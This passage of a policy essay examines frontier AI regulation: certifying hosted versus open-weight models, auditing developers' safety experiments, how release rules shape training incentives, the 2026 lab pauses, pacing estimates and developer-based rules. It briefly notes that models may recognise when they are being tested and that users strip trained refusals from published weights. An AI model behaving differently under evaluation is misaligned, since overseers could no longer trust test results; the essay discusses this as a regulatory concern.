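*Certified Safe* therefore recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. Suppose 50 employees know about a secret deployment, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 64%. The real figures could be quite different because colleagues influence each other, but when many people know the secret, a modest increase in each person's willingness to report it can make a report much more likely.

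Companies also have a reason to behave well toward a regulator whose approval they will need again. *Certified Safe* argues that this incentive is strong in AI because models soon become outdated. It is weakest in the most dangerous case, when a company believes its current model is valuable enough to decide the race. Embedded examiners would be particularly useful then, because they would not have to wait for a routine application or a tip.

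### Certifying published weights

Revoking a certificate takes a hosted model out of use, but once the weights are public, it can only stop the developer from distributing more copies and perhaps other businesses from hosting the model.

The certificate for publishing weights should therefore require stronger evidence than the certificate for hosting a model. Suppose 2% of the models that examiners approve are dangerous, and each does 100 units of harm a month while it is in use. If the regulator takes two months to withdraw a hosted model, the expected harm per approval is 0.02 × 200 = 4 units. If a published model stays in use for two years, the expected harm is 0.02 × 2,400 = 48 units. To bring that down to 4, the examiners would have to cut their error rate to about 0.17%.

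Published models also need different tests. A hosted model's safeguards may include filters and monitoring that run on the company's own servers, and these don't protect a model once its weights are published. Examiners should assume that users will also remove the model's trained refusals, and test what it can do after a determined effort to retrain it. A sensible sequence would be to certify the hosted version, watch how people use it, and only then consider an application to publish the weights.

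American law might make it difficult to require certification. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. It is also unclear whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide.

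Those protections could conflict with the strong reading of the precautionary principle. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court held that the censor had to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. If judges applied the same rule to model weights, the government would have to show that publication was dangerous, and inconclusive evidence would not be enough to block it. The government could still use test results to try to meet that burden, so there is good reason to require the tests even if the law cannot require the developer to prove safety.

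Foreign developers are a further problem. The British committee notes that Chinese companies increasingly publish their weights, and that most of the companies making the most advanced models are in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes subjecting Chinese models to the same mandatory safety tests as any others. A country could enforce that rule against businesses that sell or host an uncertified model within its borders. This would protect customers from an unreliable product, but it would do little to stop a criminal who downloads the weights and runs them privately.

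### Whether examiners could do the work

Reliable certification depends on skilled examiners, though it may not require many of them. Suppose 12 models a year need certification, and each takes 10 examiners three months. That work would occupy 30 full-time examiners. If each model also has four major updates a year, and each update takes a quarter as much work, the total rises to 60. It would be harder to find 60 people who understand frontier models and are willing to work for a government when AI companies would pay them far more. The British committee warns that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble the right skills.

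Regulators can save effort by repeating only some of a developer's experiments, as *Certified Safe* suggests. Suppose a developer submits 100 experiments and the regulator secretly chooses 10 to repeat. If the developer has falsified 20 of them, the regulator has about a 90% chance of repeating at least one of those. The chance falls to 42% if the developer has falsified five, and to 10% if it has falsified only one. Random checks are likely to catch widespread fraud but could easily miss a single false result that decides the case. The regulator should therefore always repeat the few experiments on which the safety argument most depends, and choose the rest at random.

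Governments can also license private organisations to do the testing. This would expand capacity quickly, but testers who rely on developers for business have a reason to please them. The FAA's delegation of work to Boeing's own employees shows how serious the consequences can be. The regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by collecting a fee from each developer, choosing the tester itself and keeping the final decision. It would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad report.

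Even well-staffed examiners cannot reliably judge a model's safety with unreliable tests, especially if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Certification can then at least prevent weak evidence from being treated as strong, provided that officials are free to refuse approval or limit it to a narrower use.

That freedom may not last if applications pile up. Companies with finished models would lose money every week, their customers would complain, and politicians would press the regulator to hurry. A law could relieve some of this pressure by letting developers release models that have passed the tests for the gravest dangers to a small group of vetted customers while they wait for the full review. It should not let developers publish the weights before that review is complete, because nobody could reverse publication afterward.

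## Whether these rules prevent training or only constrain release

Whether a rule prevents training doesn't depend only on whether it applies to training or to release. A company that needs a certificate only to release a model can lawfully train whatever it likes, but the requirement can still make training unprofitable. A rule on training can be easy enough to satisfy that every careful company goes ahead.

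### How a release rule affects the decision to train

Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend C on training a model. If the regulator approves the model, the company earns R from selling it, and the chance of approval is p. The model is also worth V to the company for its own work, whether or not the regulator approves it. A company that cares only about expected profit trains if

pR + V > C.

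Take a model that costs $1 billion to train and would earn $3 billion. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars.

| Chance of approval | Value of internal use | Expected return | Does the company train? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 2.7 | Yes |
| 30% | 0 | 0.9 | No |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 0% | 1.2 | 1.2 | Yes |

If the model has no internal use, training is unprofitable when the chance of approval is below one in three. A strict enough release rule therefore prevents training, even though it restricts only release. If internal use is worth $0.5 billion, the cut-off falls to one in six. In the third row, the company trains the model despite a 70% chance that it can use the model but not sell it. Once internal use alone covers the cost of training, as in the last row, no release rule can stop the training.

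A slow regulator has much the same effect as a strict one, because models soon become outdated. Suppose each month of review costs the company 10% of the revenue that remains. Even with a 90% chance of approval, a ten-month review makes training unprofitable if the model has no internal use. If internal use is worth $0.5 billion, the review has to last 17 months before training becomes unprofitable.

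The company can also improve its chances of approval. If spending another $0.2 billion on safeguards and testing raises them from 30% to 80%, the expected return after that spending is $2.2 billion, even with no internal use. The company then trains the model and takes more care over it, which is presumably what a legislature wants. The rule has this effect only if approval depends on what the developer does. If the tests are so unreliable that a careful developer fails nearly as often as a careless one, the rule discourages both.

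Most of the argument depends on V, which seems to be large. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes developers increasingly using their most capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, from more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. An Anthropic spokesperson responded, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

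V itself depends on the law. Much of a model's internal value comes from helping to build its successor, so a company that expects the regulator to refuse the successor too should value internal use less. But a company could also sell what a model produces without selling access to the model. Some people Mills spoke to expect companies to keep their most capable models internal and offer outsiders products for science, mathematics and business. Unless the law counts selling those products as release, V could stay high however rarely the regulator approves a model.

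Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds two drawbacks of controlling deployment alone. Companies would have less reason to show their models to outsiders, or to give the models tasks on which they might misbehave, so the public would know less about what the best models can do. Thieves could also steal a company's research methods and use them to build something dangerous, even if the company had never deployed a dangerous model. A rule on release could therefore leave training going at full speed and make it harder to see, unless it came with a rule on internal deployment, which most current law lacks.

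### When a showing becomes a ban

Suppose the same company also needs permission to train. It has a 90% chance of eventual approval for release and expects internal use to be worth $0.5 billion, so training would bring a net gain of $2.2 billion. If preparing the evidence costs $0.2 billion, the company should apply if it has at least a 9% chance of getting permission to train. Below that, the company won't apply, and the rule works as a ban even though the standard is possible to meet.

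Above the cut-off, the rule mostly changes how the company trains. The company spends more on isolating its computers and protecting the weights, and it starts training later.

To tell a demanding standard from a ban, it helps to ask whether anyone can say beforehand what evidence would be enough, and whether a developer may lawfully gather it. A requirement to withstand a simulated break-in meets both conditions, but a requirement to prove that an untrained model will never deceive its users meets neither, since the best evidence would have to come from the model that the rule forbids developers to train.

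A release standard can turn into a training standard if the regulator applies it early. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers approval rules that could control training, the release of weights, or customers' access to a hosted model. It favours asking developers to make their safety case for release before development begins. Developers would then have to provide the most difficult proof when they have the least evidence.

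The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, is at the far end of the scale. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed. They include Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

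The signatories openly call this a prohibition rather than presenting it as a safety standard. It differs from a demanding licence because a developer could not lift it just by producing good evidence. Other scientists and the public would also have to be persuaded, and the public might still refuse after the scientists had agreed. Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops shows that good evidence does not always win public approval.

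In another respect the prohibition is narrower than a general bar on frontier training, because it covers only systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. But a government enforcing it would have to judge in advance which training runs might produce such a system. Since capabilities are hard to forecast, it would probably have to forbid some runs that would have produced much weaker systems.

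Westover expects an impossible safety standard to end up too lax in practice. Nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so a law that required one would, taken literally, stop development. But companies and politicians would press hard for progress to continue, and Westover thinks auditors would probably end up accepting weak arguments, which would let companies carry on as before with official approval. Westover also thinks a pause could last too long, but worries about this less.

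I would not expect officials to hold such a standard steady for long under either kind of pressure.

A legislature that wants to stop training would do better to forbid it openly and state the conditions for lifting the ban, as the signatories did.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and it also held back its largest planned run. Many other jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

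This case shows that a company can stop important training for a while and then resume, and that a condition such as "fix the containment first" may take weeks to meet rather than years. But it is poor evidence of how a legal standard would affect training, because OpenAI chose the conditions and decided when it had met them. A company that sets its own standard is unlikely to choose one it can't meet.

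Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage, before pretraining. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company kept selling its existing models. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to projects such as alignment. One reader of StanislavKrym's post about the delay wondered whether it was a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later phases, as it would have done anyway. The announcement does not rule this out, although moving so many staff suggests that something changed.

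The six-week delay may have had little effect on the pace of AI progress. The median estimate at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, is that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or one to two hours for each day without pretraining. Eli Lifland, who works there, reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) but thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its research and development, so its staff could keep improving their methods during the delay.

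Several other estimates use the same group's models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be delayed by rules that make a company wait before using each new model for AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed capping the share of a company's computation used to make models more capable.

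| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| The same 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
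| 15% cap on computation for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", when AI research by AI accelerates sharply | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting periods slow progress more than the pretraining delay does because they apply to every new model. Even so, Gould and Bostock point out that researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The estimates are for different milestones and all depend on one group's assumptions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, they suggest that a government wanting to slow AI progress should limit research as a whole, because delaying a single training run leaves most of that research unaffected.

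*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait would provide between a sixth and a third of that time. Anthropic has so far adopted only the 14-day version, as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

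A short delay can still be worthwhile. The estimate of two to three days measures how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, but Anthropic said it wanted the time to improve security and alignment. If the six weeks prevent someone from stealing the weights, the delay has served its purpose even if those capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that makes AI safer without delaying capabilities, by moving computation from customers to safety research, mostly early on. In the model, this lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe from full-speed development to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on how much a given amount of research improves safety, which nobody has measured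 well. If alignment needs years of human thought, extra computation will not replace that time.

### Whether training would move elsewhere

If a country restricts training, less careful people may do it instead. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gave a hypothetical example in which development has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company leads it, but only 60% if anyone else does. In that case, a careful company that stops alone could reduce the chance that development goes well.

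Stopping is safer only if d, the chance that a rival takes the developer's place, is below 50%, because carrying on means a 20% risk of disaster and stopping means a risk of 40% × d. For a single company, d is probably high, because the leading American developers are closely matched. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone.

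OpenAI's August pause was a small test of whether one lab's restraint lets its rivals race ahead. Anthropic did not join the pause, and said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Anthropic later disclosed a pause of its own and then postponed pretraining. It did not simply use OpenAI's restraint to race ahead, though outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI's example influenced it.

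A law that binds every domestic developer removes the domestic part of the problem. Companies may not be able to do this themselves. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

A delay could still help foreign developers catch up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay might use up an eighth of the lead or more. The real loss is probably smaller. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distil, by training their own models on the outputs, and less advanced research to steal. And if the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or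 three days because research continues in the meantime, it also gives rivals only about two or three days.

Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than America's lead, so an international agreement will probably be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Westover adds that other countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, and that a last-minute pause leaves no time for diplomacy.

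Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) also warns against halting progress only to resume it from a worse position. Leicht prefers adjusting the speed to how well society is coping. His objection applies to Lifland's plan if the talks drag on. A country that has already stopped may also have less to offer in exchange for others stopping.

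Export controls could allow a longer delay by keeping advanced chips from rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three American bills that Amodei supports for this purpose: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These controls don't make foreign developers more careful. Only shared standards or an agreement could do that, and so far the United States and China have taken smaller steps, such as a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

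A release rule applies to anyone who sells in the country, so a company can't avoid it by training abroad and selling at home. A training rule that covers only data centres in the country is easier to avoid. A government can partly prevent this by applying the rule to a company's training wherever it takes place.

### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing the whole regulatory system on companies. A law would apply to a developer because of, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or computation. They expect frontier development in the United States to involve about five to ten companies.

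They think rules triggered by a model's training computation are already outdated. Soon after the veto of California's SB 1047 in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which used reinforcement learning to reason before it answered and performed better when it had more time to reason. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The computation is also hard to count. If a run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, a regulator has to decide whether to count the repeated part twice. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all of its use might count as training.

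A rule that applies to the developer avoids many of these puzzles and can cover the internal use that makes V large. It can require a company to protect its research secrets, or to watch for insiders sabotaging its safety systems, at every stage and between training runs. It also lets officials see the company's work as a whole. But it does not settle how strict the law should be, which Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open. The same spending threshold could trigger anything from a duty to publish reports to a licence for every training run.

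The AI Futures Project's proposals show how wide the range is. Lifland and colleagues set out four:

- **A temporary halt:** Companies stop improving their models. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computation to run models for outside customers.
- **Minimum shares:** Companies devote, for instance, 70% of their computation to outside customers and 25% to safety research, and publish the code and results of that research.
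- **A limit on models used for AI research:** Companies may use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.
- **A risk ceiling:** Independent assessors keep each company below a set level of danger, such as a 1% existential risk per month.

The halt is the opposite of a release rule, since it forbids new training and requires companies to keep selling their existing models. Minimum shares would leave at most 5% of computation for everything else, which would severely slow research without banning any particular training run. The risk ceiling comes closest to the strong reading of the precautionary principle, but its example figure of 1% a month is very permissive because it adds up to a risk of more than 11% over a year.

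Auditors can check limits on computation without deciding whether a model is safe. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computation to 19% and more than doubles the share for customers. But such a limit treats careful and careless research alike. Companies would also argue over what counts as capabilities research, since work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) favours combining a cap with a rule keeping new models out of AI research, because the cap slows research immediately and the rule has more effect in the long run.

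Developer rules can miss small companies. If the threshold is $1 billion a year, the law would not cover a firm that spends $50 million retraining a powerful model whose weights somebody else has published, however dangerous the result. A large developer might also try to avoid the threshold by splitting its work among affiliates. Counting affiliates together would deal with that, but covering small firms needs a separate trigger based on what a model can do.
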